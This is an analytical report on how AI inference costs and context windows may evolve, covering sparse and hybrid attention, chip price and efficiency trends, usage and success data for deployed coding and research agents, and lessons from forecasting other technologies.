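The server can also keep the whole cache and read only part of it. In DeepSeek-V3.2, a small scoring network called the indexer rates every earlier token, and full attention then covers only the 2,048 with the highest scores, or 1.6% of a 128,000-token input. DeepSeek found no substantial loss of quality, and the model scored four points higher than its predecessor on an independent test of reasoning over long inputs.

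The indexer still has to rate every earlier token. Its computation grows with the square of the prompt length when the model processes a prompt (*ADIndex*, 2026), and in proportion to the context length for each token the model generates. *IndexCache* (2026) notes that this becomes a significant share of the attention computation on long inputs. If rating a token took a tenth of the compute of full attention in Llama 3 70B, the quadratic part would exceed the rest of the computation at about a million tokens instead of 107,000. Sparse attention of this kind raises that threshold by roughly the same factor as it reduces the quadratic computation.

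Developers can cut the indexer's work by letting several layers reuse one layer's selection, but accuracy can fall if too many layers share it. *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) reports no clear loss for DeepSeek-V3.2 on any of three long-input tests when one layer in eight made its own selection. When only one in 32 did, the score on LongBench v2 fell by 29.8 points. Extra training reduced that loss to 5.2 points, so part of the loss occurred because the model had not adapted to the change.

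*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), published in June, describes a design that merges neighbouring tokens into a single cache entry before selecting which entries to use. With a million tokens of context, the larger of its two new models needs 27% of V3.2's computation per generated token and 10% of its cache, while the smaller needs 10% and 7%. In September, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reported reducing the cache to 890 bytes per token by sharing entries between layers and storing them in about four bits per number. A million tokens therefore take 0.89 gigabytes, compared with 328 for Llama 3 70B. Lengthening V4.1-Flash's context from 4,000 tokens to a million increases its computation per generated token by only a quarter.

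These are the developer's own figures, and the last one makes the model look more efficient than it is on existing chips. DeepSeek counts a four-bit operation as a quarter of a 16-bit one, although its V4 report says that existing chips run mixed four- and eight-bit operations no faster than pure eight-bit ones. At least one layer still scans the whole input for every token the model generates. DeepSeek also warns that the model may select the wrong entries in situations the company has not tested.

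From V3.2 to V4.1-Flash, the cache shrank about 57-fold in roughly a year, but it cannot keep shrinking at that rate. Another 57-fold reduction would leave about 16 bytes per token, only four times the size of the plain text, and a third such reduction would leave too little to reproduce the text exactly.

Memory already limits the length of context windows much less than it used to. Epoch AI has considered a hypothetical window of ten billion tokens, enough to hold eight months of what appears on a computer screen. Storing the key-value cache for that window would take about 41,000 H100s with Llama 3 70B's design and about 110 with V4.1-Flash's.

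### Recurrent and hybrid designs

A recurrent layer keeps a table of fixed size and updates it with each token, so it does the same amount of work per token at any length. In the simplest version, the layer adds the product of the new token's value and key to the table:

S(t) = S(t − 1) + v(t) × k(t)ᵀ

A fixed-size table can't hold an unlimited amount of text, so later tokens blur earlier ones. Developers therefore combine many recurrent layers with a few full-attention layers, which can still look up exact details. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) explains that only the full-attention layers in these hybrids add to the cache. With seven recurrent layers for every full-attention layer, the cache is an eighth of the usual size.

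These savings combine with those from smaller cache entries. According to *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), the open-weight model Ring-2.5-1T saves about eightfold from its mix of layers and 4.5-fold from compression, or roughly 36-fold in all. *Exact Linear Attention* (2026) cites a speed test of another hybrid, Kimi Linear. With a million tokens of context, Kimi Linear took 1.84 milliseconds per generated token, compared with 11.48 milliseconds for a design that uses full attention in every layer. At those speeds, generating a million tokens would take Kimi Linear 31 minutes and the full-attention design 3.2 hours.

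*Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) points out that the full-attention layers left in a hybrid model still make long inputs expensive. A hybrid with one full-attention layer in eight can cut that cost about eightfold, but doubling a long prompt still quadruples the attention computation in those layers. Eliminating that growth would mean giving up exact lookup or making the remaining full-attention layers sparse too.

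### What surcharges suggest about cost

Few outsiders know how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google design their attention mechanisms, but their prices give some indication. If their models worked like Llama 3 70B, a million-token prompt would cost about five times as much per token to read as a 100,000-token prompt. OpenAI only doubles its input price for long requests to Astra. AI Central reports that with GPT-5.4, the higher rate applied to the whole session once a request passed 272,000 tokens. Anthropic has had no surcharge for long prompts on most of its large models since March 2026.

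Either these companies' costs rise less steeply than Llama's, or long requests are rare enough for short ones to subsidise them. Price lists don't show which explanation is right. The second would no longer hold if agents routinely filled their context windows.

Anthropic's small Haiku 5.5 is the exception, with a fivefold surcharge above 100,000 tokens. This is consistent with the compute that small models need. Their weights take less compute per token, so attention overtakes them at a shorter context length, and a flat price covers less of the cost of long requests. The crossover comes at about 31,000 earlier tokens in Llama 3 8B, 53,000 in the 70B model and 98,000 in Llama 3.1 405B.

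Subquadratic charges 40 cents to fill Savant's four-million-token window. With full attention, processing that many tokens would cost at least $12 in chip time for Llama 3 70B and $2.40 even for Llama 3 8B. Dotson says Savant uses sparse attention, and the price makes that claim believable unless the company is selling at a heavy loss.

### Ten years of cheaper hardware

Hardware is the more predictable part of a ten-year price projection. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that its cost falls 30% a year, which compounds to

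1 / 0.7^10 ≈ 35

That assumption is based on Epoch AI's estimate that performance per dollar improves by 30% a year, which compounds to only about a 14-fold gain over ten years. Epoch AI's newer estimate, which covers all AI chips sold, is higher.

| Hardware trend | Yearly factor | Factor over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 30% more performance per dollar | 1.30 | 14 |
| 30% lower cost | 1.43 | 35 |
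| Chips sold in 2023–2025 | 1.49 (90% interval 1.36 to 1.66) | 54 (22 to 159) |

The first and last rows differ partly because Epoch AI's older trend includes the cost of the server around the chip. The newer trend also covers only twelve quarters, in which progress was very uneven. Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

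A comparison over a longer period supports the middle of the table. Nvidia's GB300, from 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and does about 200 times as much arithmetic at peak speed, so a dollar buys roughly 37 times as much. Another 35-fold gain by 2036 would therefore roughly match the past decade's gain. However, these figures count only peak arithmetic, while writing text with a long context depends mainly on how fast the chip reads memory.

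Part of the current price of AI chips is profit that competition could remove. Google's TPU v6e offers 2.5 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300, but Epoch AI bases the TPU's cost on what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the GB300's price includes a large margin for Nvidia. Lower margins could perhaps halve the price buyers pay, but only once.

Energy efficiency has to keep improving, or electricity will eventually limit how far costs can fall. If it stopped improving, the work an H100 does in an hour would always use 7 cents of electricity, and its total cost could never fall more than 29-fold from $2. So far there is no sign of efficiency stalling. Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* reports a rate that compounds to about 29-fold over ten years. If total cost fell by the same factor, electricity would stay at around 4% of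 it.

*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that chips made with CMOS, the technology behind practically all computer chips, can become at most about 200 times as energy-efficient as they were at the time. The estimate is based on the energy that an ideal chip would lose in its wiring and switches. If efficiency grows by 40% a year, chips would reach this limit around 2039, and in 2036 they could still improve by a factor of 2.5.

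The estimate is meant to be right only to within a factor of ten. If the true limit is ten times lower, chips will reach it in about 2032, and the last few years of the 35-fold projection will be doubtful. If it is ten times higher, energy won't affect this forecast.

### How long algorithms could keep up

The threefold yearly gain that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to algorithms would compound to

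3^10 ≈ 59,000

Combined with a 35-fold hardware gain, the algorithmic gain would cut the price of a fixed result by a factor of about two million. Almost all the uncertainty is in the algorithmic factor, and each known way to achieve it can lower the price only so far.

The most obvious source of the 59,000-fold gain is smaller models. V4.1-Flash uses 16 billion weights for each token it writes. If smaller models supplied the whole gain, its successor in 2036 would do the same work with about 270,000 weights per token, which is hard to believe. Distillation has helped a great deal so far, but Denain's minimum size for a good general agent limits how far models can shrink.

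A model can also use only a small share of its weights for each token. V4.1-Flash already does this, using 3% of the 552 billion weights in its main network. The server must still keep all the weights in memory, though. Different users' tokens also need different weights, so batches must be larger before users share much of the work of reading weights from memory.

Shorter reasoning saves money. Without its hidden reasoning, the output of OpenAI's sample request would have cost about one-seventh as much. But shortening the reasoning usually lowers accuracy. On eight reasoning tests, V4.1-Flash scored 67.1% at a low effort setting and 76.3% at the highest, where it used roughly 2.5 times as many tokens. Epoch AI also says that models seem to be getting exponentially better at problems they solve without written reasoning. If they are improving because they are larger, each token they still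 generate costs more.

If these methods go nearly as far as they can, fewer bits per number might give another factor of 4, shorter reasoning a factor of 7, and smaller models a factor of 10, though the 10 is a guess. Together they would give a factor of 280, enough for about five years at the threefold rate. The remaining factor of about 210 would have to come from methods nobody uses yet.

Such methods may well appear, since DeepSeek's 57-fold smaller cache would have been hard to predict two years earlier. But that cache mainly lowers the cost of long inputs and does little to reduce the cost of the short questions on which the threefold rate is based.

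Costs also have more room to fall for a task that now needs the largest model and tens of thousands of reasoning tokens than for one that a small model already does in a few hundred tokens. This is consistent with Emberson and Roodman's finding that prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given score. For a task that is already cheap, a more cautious projection would assume that algorithms improve threefold a year until about 2031 and then stop improving. With the same hardware trend, the cost would fall about 8,600-fold in total, less than a two-hundredth of the fall in the full projection.

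### Temporary and permanent constraints

A shortage of chips, memory or electricity raises prices until suppliers build more factories and power stations, which takes years but not decades. If a shortage doubled the rental price of chips, it would cancel about two years of hardware progress at 30% a year. If supply caught up by 2036, the shortage would have delayed some of the gains without reducing the total by that year. If rental prices were still twice what they would be without the shortage, the 35-fold gain would be 18-fold.

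DeepSeek's 2026 report on V4.1-Flash names calculation, storage and data transfer as the main obstacle to lower costs, and DeepSeek redesigned the model largely to save memory. Its V4 report, also from 2026, adds that chips can hit their power limit and slow down when they calculate, read memory and communicate at full speed at the same time. It asks manufacturers to leave more power headroom. Both problems are expensive, but they are engineering limits rather than fundamental physical ones.

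The quadratic growth of attention compute with context length is also temporary in practice. It comes from a design choice, and by late 2026 at least one developer had nearly eliminated it at a million tokens. It could return at a hundred million tokens if one layer still scans the whole context.

Other limits will remain under any design. A model has to process every token at least once, so the computation needed to read an input grows at least in proportion to its length. Reproducing any passage exactly requires storage that grows with the text, even if only by a few bytes per token. CMOS chips also have a maximum efficiency, though its exact value is uncertain and a different technology could exceed it.

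Time may be the hardest of these limits to overcome for agents that work on long tasks. Each generated token depends on the ones before it, so more chips can't shorten a single run indefinitely. Epoch AI quotes OpenAI researcher Noam Brown as saying that experiments become much harder to repeat when a model takes three hours to respond. If an agent needs a month for a task, its developers get at most twelve rounds of trial and improvement a year on such tasks. They can run many agents in parallel, but they still have to wait a month to see whether a change worked.

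## What deployed systems show about use, spending and failure

So far, people rarely leave an agent to work alone for an hour. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. In early 2026 the median turn was about 45 seconds, and only about one in a thousand ran for more than 40 minutes. Short turns are compatible with heavy use, since Claude Code's users spent an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to Anthropic.

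The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests that the fall came from new users, whose number had doubled in a few weeks, and from people returning to more tightly defined work after the holidays. A trend line drawn in early January would not have predicted the fall. The median turn stayed between 40 and 55 seconds throughout.

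These are running times, so they can't be compared directly with METR's horizons. Anthropic still concludes that people give its models less freedom than the models can handle. Part of its evidence is that the longest turns lengthened smoothly, without jumps when new models came out. This suggests turn length depended on users' trust and habits and on the product, as well as on the model.

People also supervise differently as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Some of this difference may arise because people who dislike working this way probably stop using Claude Code long before their 750th session.

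### Success on real research tasks

OpenAI has published success rates for the tasks its own researchers give to agents. An AI classifier judges whether each task succeeded and estimates how long it would have taken a person. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks from the previous six months.

Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* used the same data to estimate an 80% horizon, counting only success without intervention. The horizon was roughly 15 minutes for January to July, and it was no longer in July alone. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the agents succeeded without intervention only 86% of the time. METR's 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview was about 12 times as long, but it was measured on different tasks.

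OpenAI's November update seems to show the opposite. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that unassisted success on four- to eight-hour tasks rose from 13% in March to 35% in October, while success on two- to four-hour tasks doubled. Both findings can be true. To see how, we can assume that typical tasks in the two groups take three and six hours, and draw a logistic curve like METR's through the two success rates for each month.

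| Month | Success at 3 hours | Success at 6 hours | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 23% | 13% | 54 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 46% | 35% | 2.4 hours | 17 minutes |

The 50% horizon more than doubles while the 80% horizon barely changes, because the agents improved a lot on long tasks and very little on short ones. Both curves give a success rate of 87% or 88% on a task of seven or eight minutes, close to the 86% that Naam reports, which the calculation did not use. But each curve is based on two points and extends to much shorter tasks than those points cover, so the 80% figures are rough.

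If the pattern is real, it casts doubt on forecasts of high reliability, because the projected dates for a 99% horizon of eight hours were calculated by assuming that horizons grow equally fast at every success rate. At OpenAI, the tasks a researcher could delegate with an 80% success rate and no intervention were hardly longer in October than in March.

Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives unassisted success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the software that serves models to users. Agents did better at communication (69%) and analysis (58%) than at building research infrastructure (43%). The researchers OpenAI interviewed complained that work can look finished but contain mistakes that take a lot of effort to correct.

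Anthropic's records of its own research also show fast growth in AI use, with people still in charge. According to The Rundown AI, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt, under human supervision. Naam points out that Anthropic recorded no research tasks that its AI completed autonomously. Both companies are measuring their own work and rely partly on their own models to rate it.

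### More code and less human review

The best evidence on output comes from a single software company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before accepting. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling accepted pull requests per engineer within a year. Pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

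AI probably caused only part of that rise. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, relative to colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months. Their main estimate is that output rose 1.46-fold. Two other methods, which use only people who had not yet adopted AI as the comparison, put the average gain at about 14% and 18%, and neither result is clearly different from zero. The researchers think these methods underestimate an effect that grows with use. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and doubled only after about nine months. But productive developers also use the tools more, which may explain part of the growth with use.

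The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes stayed about the same, so there was no sudden collapse in quality. Changes also got larger, with the median rising from 35 lines to 61, which counts against the idea that developers met the target by splitting up their work. Human review, however, became much thinner:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
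| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

A stable revert rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because developers undo a change only when somebody notices a problem, and people were looking less closely. He and colleagues accept that their measures miss defects that surface late and code that becomes hard to maintain. They also regard their estimates as an upper bound, because the company put no limit on AI spending and had many new code repositories. Adopting AI raised output by about 44% in repositories created since 2022, compared with 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from zero.

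Human review became less common in open-source AI projects too, though mostly among the heaviest users of AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers repositories from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and the typical rate for AI-written ones was about eight percentage points lower. The gap disappears when the analysis is weighted by contributor. Among contributors the study calls "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

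A port, which rewrites an existing program in another language or for another system, is about as favourable a job as an agent can get, because the old program already defines what the new one should do and developers can compare the two at every stage. The supervised port of Bun, a program for running JavaScript outside a web browser, covered 535,496 lines in 11 days. That is nearly 49,000 lines a day, or about 800 times the size of the median pull request at He and colleagues' company. The port shows how fast agents can work when the goal is settled and the results are easy to check, but because people supervised it, it provides little evidence of how reliable the agents would have been alone.

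In mathematics, where checking is slower, errors can surface after results are released. OpenAI released a set of AI-generated results on 6 October 2026, many with formal proofs. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, as The Rundown AI reports.

If agents speed up AI research, they could also steepen the trends in this report. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, according to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* These figures did not come from a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

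### Spending on agents, and how much context they use

At He and colleagues' company, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Pull requests per developer rose only about 1.7-fold over the same period, so the tool's cost per pull request went from about $1.60 to $19. Some of the increase came from developers switching to Claude Code from Cursor, another coding tool, whose cost is missing from the figures. The $19 is still small compared with wages, since a developer who opens 44 pull requests a month spends around half a working day on each.

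OpenAI's researchers use far more. The figures below value a day's use at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

| 2026 | Median researcher | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-August | Over $600 | Over $7,000 |
| September | $1,500 | $11,000 |
| October | $2,400 | $23,000 |

Over 21 working days, the October median comes to about $50,000 a month, nearly 60 times the spending per developer at the software company in April. OpenAI's researchers aren't typical customers, because their employer makes the models and pays only what it costs to run them. But in an OpenAI survey of 101 people, the median respondent said, in answer to a hypothetical question, that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents.

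The growth is also much faster than any measured fall in prices. Median use rose about fourfold in two months. At the 13-fold yearly fall that Emberson and Roodman estimated, the cost of a fixed result drops by only about a third in that time. Researchers were running more agents for longer. According to OpenAI, the research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday by mid-August, and by October the average was 5.7 per researcher, up from less than one before June. The researchers may also have switched to more expensive models, such as GPT-6 Astra.

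Such uneven use makes flat-rate plans hard to price. In October the researcher at the 90th percentile used nearly ten times as much as the median researcher. If customers differ as widely, a subscription priced to cover the heaviest users is a bad deal for most people, and one priced for typical users loses money on the heaviest. Usage limits or per-token charges solve this for the seller, but the customer's bill can then grow quickly. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* presents its mix of subscriptions and usage-based pricing as letting customers spend more as they find more value.

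Spending is a poor measure of how much context people use. At Astra's list price, $2,400 pays for 240 million input tokens in ordinary requests or 120 million in long ones. A researcher could spend that amount on about 130 requests that fill the context window or on thousands of short ones.

Subquadratic's chief executive, Alex Whedon, put typical business use at 100,000 to 200,000 tokens. He also told Dotson that people need time to break the habit of economising on tokens, and that existing applications can improve when customers supply much more information. His company sells a four-million-token context window, so he has an interest in describing short inputs as a habit customers should drop. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could show how much context their customers send by publishing the distribution of request lengths.

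### Why agents do worse at work than on tests

A test usually gives the agent everything it needs. In CORE-Bench, for example, the agent receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the success rate on this benchmark rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later.

Agents at work may lack much of what they need. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 stops by Claude and 500,000 interruptions by users in Claude Code. Claude most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%). In 13% of stops the request was vague or incomplete, and in 12% Claude lacked a password or another form of access. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%).

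A better model would prevent some of these stops, but not those where the user hasn't decided between two reasonable designs. A longer context window helps only if somebody wrote the missing information down. This may be why the 80% horizon at OpenAI barely moved. If about one short task in eight needs a person for reasons like these, success on short tasks can't rise much above 87%, however capable the model becomes.

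Users also intervene when the agent hasn't failed. In 7% of interruptions the user had already received enough help to carry on alone, and in 5% the user changed the requirements. Naam's estimate counts every intervention against the agent, so it somewhat understates the agent's ability. But that is the right way to count for someone who wants to hand over the work and leave.

Mistakes at work also have consequences, so people restrict what agents may do. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as limited permissions, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible. An agent that must wait for approval will have short unattended runs even if it would have made no mistakes. Almost half of the actions were in software engineering, where errors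 are often easy to undo, so people in other industries may be even more cautious.

Finally, people change which tasks they delegate as models improve. Suppose an agent's success rate rises from 60% to 80% on easy tasks and from 20% to 40% on hard ones. If easy tasks fall from three-quarters of what users delegate to one-quarter, overall success stays at 50%. Agents could therefore have improved between January and July even though the 80% horizon stayed flat, because a 15-minute task that researchers delegated in July may have been harder for an agent than one they delegated in January.

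The opposite bias can arise if people learn which tasks agents are good at and delegate more of those. OpenAI says its mix of tasks changed between March and October, so better choices of task by its researchers may explain part of the rise in success. Rerunning March's tasks with October's agents would separate this effect from improvement in the agents.

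## How long exponential trends have lasted in other technologies

None of the AI series covers ten years. METR's time horizons go back to 2019, and Zhu's quality-adjusted price index covers 18 months. Other technologies have decades of price records, which researchers have used to test how well a trend fitted at one date predicted later prices.

### Forecasting from past dates

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected yearly costs and production figures for 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminium and beer. They accepted only series of at least ten years, so no AI series would have qualified. For each technology, they used a method called hindcasting, in which they picked a past date, fitted a formula to the data before it, forecast the later costs and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. They repeated this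 for each successive date.

Two of their six formulas, Moore's law and Wright's law, forecast especially well. Under the general form of Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. Under Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Wright's law was only slightly more accurate, because production usually grows exponentially, so cumulative production doubles at regular intervals. A formula that combined the two laws fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it.

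Moore's law predicts a technology's cost from time, and Wright's law predicts it from cumulative production. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one of these forecasts is wrong, the other is usually wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount, so switching between them does little to reduce the error.

Errors also grow the further ahead a forecast goes. Nagy and colleagues used data up to 2009 to forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, give or take a factor of two. Their forecast for 2030 was 2 cents, give or take a factor of about five.

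Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out a rule for this growth. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of cost, μ the average yearly change and n a random shock with standard deviation K. After a shock, the cost continues from its new level and has no tendency to return to the old line. The forecast therefore starts from the latest cost and applies the average change over the last m years. For a forecast τ years ahead,

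variance of the error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks. The second comes from error in the estimated slope, and it grows with the square of the forecast horizon.

The rule was tested on about 6,400 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead, each based on only five yearly changes. Errors grew with distance as the rule predicts, but the average squared error was about twice as large as predicted. A year of unusually fast or slow progress tends to be followed by another like it. A model that allowed for this matched the errors well, though beyond 11 years there were signs that progress was slower than forecast.

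Farmer and Lafond's choice of technologies probably makes extrapolation look more reliable than it is. They started with 66 and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, which could have excluded trends that ran for a few years and then stopped. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) write in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* that the inflation-adjusted costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant.

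### Ten years ahead from three years of data

Suppose the price of a token of fixed quality has fallen 40% a year for three years, or 0.51 a year in natural logarithms. Technologies that improve faster also have larger shocks, and Farmer and Lafond fitted a line to this relation:

K = 0.02 + 0.76 × (yearly fall in natural logarithms)

That gives a K of about 0.41. The standard deviation of the ten-year error is then

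0.41 × √(10 + 10²/3) ≈ 2.7

which is a factor of about 15 up or down. The central forecast is a 165-fold fall, and about two times in three the result should lie between 11-fold and 2,400-fold. The 95% range runs from a price slightly above today's to a 32,000-fold fall. With 30 years of data the factor of 15 would shrink to about 4, because three-quarters of the variance comes from the poorly measured slope.

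Even this estimate is optimistic, because it takes K from other technologies. If a forecaster estimates K from the same three yearly changes, the errors follow a Student distribution with infinite variance, and the 95% range stretches by a factor of about 100,000 in each direction. For this reason, Farmer and Lafond always used at least four changes. Allowing for runs of good and bad years widens the range further.

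For a price that falls tenfold a year, the fitted line gives a K of 1.8 and an error factor above 100,000. But that rate is far outside the data. Genome sequencing had the fastest price decline of the 53 technologies, and its price fell by a factor of 2.3 a year.

The random walk also assumes that the average rate μ never changes. METR's doubling time is 207, 131 or 89 days depending on the starting year, and Emberson and Roodman found that the price of reaching a test score falls more slowly as the score gets older. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems judge research experiments, found that the trend in its main measure changed in December 2025. Fitting two lines with a break at the release of GPT-5.2, instead of one line, raised the R² from 0.82 to 0.96. *TasteVal* repeated the search for a break on 3,000 simulated series that had none, so its p-value of less than 0.001 accounts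 for having tried many dates.

In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) studied 1.74 million catalogue records of electronic components. They looked closely at 29 properties for jumps, meaning periods when the best products improved by more than about 26% a year, and found that 78% of these lasted a single year. Adding twenty indicators of product mix and competition did not help them forecast the next jump. But Farmer and Lafond's simulations suggest that occasional large shocks mainly hurt short forecasts, because the shocks average out over many years. Context windows have had only two or three such jumps since 2023, too few to average out.

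The unit of measurement also has to stay the same for a trend to be extrapolated. A kilowatt-hour has not changed since 1980, but measures of AI are less stable because tokenizers change, training data can contain the test questions, and METR has replaced or enlarged its tasks twice. The hindcasts apply least to context windows, because the hindcasts tested costs and a context window is a specification that a company chooses.

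*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places AI models on one capability scale and, in a small hindcast, finds that a forecast made in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the progress that followed. The hindcast covers only one starting date and about a year of results, and Epoch AI's fit to context windows later overestimated growth by a much larger margin.

Even a close fit to past data, such as the R² of at least 0.96 that Kwa and colleagues found across 12 models, does not show where a curve will bend. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) argued from METR's data that growth is levelling off or possibly linear. The horizons METR has published since then make that unlikely for its own tasks so far, but they provide little evidence about 2036. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that extrapolation assumes continuity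 and cannot predict breakthroughs or plateaus. Someone who understands what drives a trend can sometimes forecast it better than extrapolation does.

### Processor clock speed

A processor's clock speed is the number of cycles it runs per second. Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues report in *CPU DB* that Intel's 4004, the first single-chip microprocessor, ran at up to 740 kilohertz in November 1971. By October 2003 the Pentium 4 ran at 3.2 gigahertz. Clock speeds therefore rose more than 4,000-fold in 32 years, or about 30% a year, and closer to 40% a year towards the end.

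The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) explains what sustained this. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues showed what happens when engineers shrink a transistor's dimensions and voltage by the same factor κ, typically 1.4 per generation. About κ² times as many transistors fit on the chip, each switches κ times as fast, and each switch uses κ³ times less energy. The power per unit of area is therefore multiplied by

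κ² × κ × 1/κ³ = 1

and the chip gets faster without getting hotter.

But voltage could not keep falling. A transistor needs a certain voltage to turn on, and lowering that threshold makes leakage current rise exponentially. Energy per switch depends on the square of the voltage, so with a fixed voltage it falls only by a factor of κ per generation, and power per unit of area would double each time. Chips were also reaching the limit of cheap air cooling, which Horowitz (2014) puts at around 100 watts. Single-processor performance had grown by more than 50% a year until about 2004, according to the National Research Council, and growth then slowed sharply.

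Engineers could see this coming only shortly beforehand. A 2003 article in ACM Queue warned that voltage scaling would have to slow or stop, and that chips would need a prohibitive amount of power if designers carried on as before. AnandTech's *10GHz by 2005 running at < 1 volt* had reported Intel's claim that processors would reach 10 gigahertz by 2005. According to TechSpot, Intel's planned successor to the Pentium 4 reportedly drew 150 watts at only 2.8 gigahertz, and Intel cancelled it in May 2004.

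If the 40% trend had continued from 2003, clock speeds would have reached about 34 gigahertz in 2010, close to the 30 gigahertz that some people predicted. Semiconductor Engineering's *A decade at the ceiling* describes a much later Intel chip, which reached 4.4 gigahertz, as only marginally faster than a 2004 Pentium 4.

Breaking the trend into its causes would have helped a forecaster. The computer architect Doug Burger attributed about 17% a year to faster transistors and about 18% to splitting each instruction into more, shorter stages. The second source was bound to run out, because each further split added less speed and used more power. The yearly gain that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to AI algorithms is probably bound to run out too.

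Trend charts can hide the difference between data and forecasts. *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic*, a chart in Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, takes its points for 2001 to 2016 from the chip industry's 2002 roadmap. The line looks unbroken, but most of those points were still forecasts when the book was published, and clock speeds never reached them.

Computing kept improving after clock speed stalled, as designers put several processors on each chip. Sun, Agostini and colleagues (2019) collected data on more than 4,000 products and found that performance kept rising for graphics processors, the kind of chip most AI models now run on. The stall mainly hurt customers whose work was one long sequence of steps and couldn't run in parallel. Context windows could also stop growing, with summaries and retrieval providing further improvement as parallel chips did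 for computing.

### Memory chips, genomes and solar panels

The next table applies the error rule to five of Farmer and Lafond's series, using all the years available for each and ignoring correlation between years. The last column is one standard deviation.

| Technology | Years of data | Average yearly fall in cost | Expected fall over ten more years | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 38 | 39% | 150-fold | 2.4 |
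| Memory chips (DRAM) | 37 | 36% | 90-fold | 3.9 |
| Hard disks | 20 | 44% | 330-fold | 3.5 |
| Genome sequencing | 13 | 57% | 4,400-fold | 35 |
| Solar modules | 34 | 10% | 2.7-fold | 1.7 |

Zhu's figure of 40% a year for AI would be within the range of the hardware trends, but no trend in this section matches the tenfold and 13-fold yearly falls in AI prices.

Memory chips got roughly ten million times cheaper over the 37 years. Shrinking transistors sustained the fall because each generation put about twice as many on a chip of similar size and cost. The fall was uneven, however, and with shocks as large as those in the data, the price should rise in about one year out of eight even while the long-run trend continues. A year of flat or rising token prices, as in Zhu's index for early 2026, is therefore weak evidence that a trend has ended.

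Much of the fall in the cost of genome sequencing came from a change of method. From about 2008, laboratories moved to machines that read millions of DNA fragments in parallel, and costs dropped much faster than before. Specialists knew such machines were coming, but extrapolating from earlier prices would have missed their effect. *The real cost of sequencing* describes the long exponential trends of the computer industry as many overlapping S-curves, each from a separate innovation. A trend of this kind lasts only as long as new methods arrive before the old ones level off, and it is impossible to tell from past prices alone whether they will.

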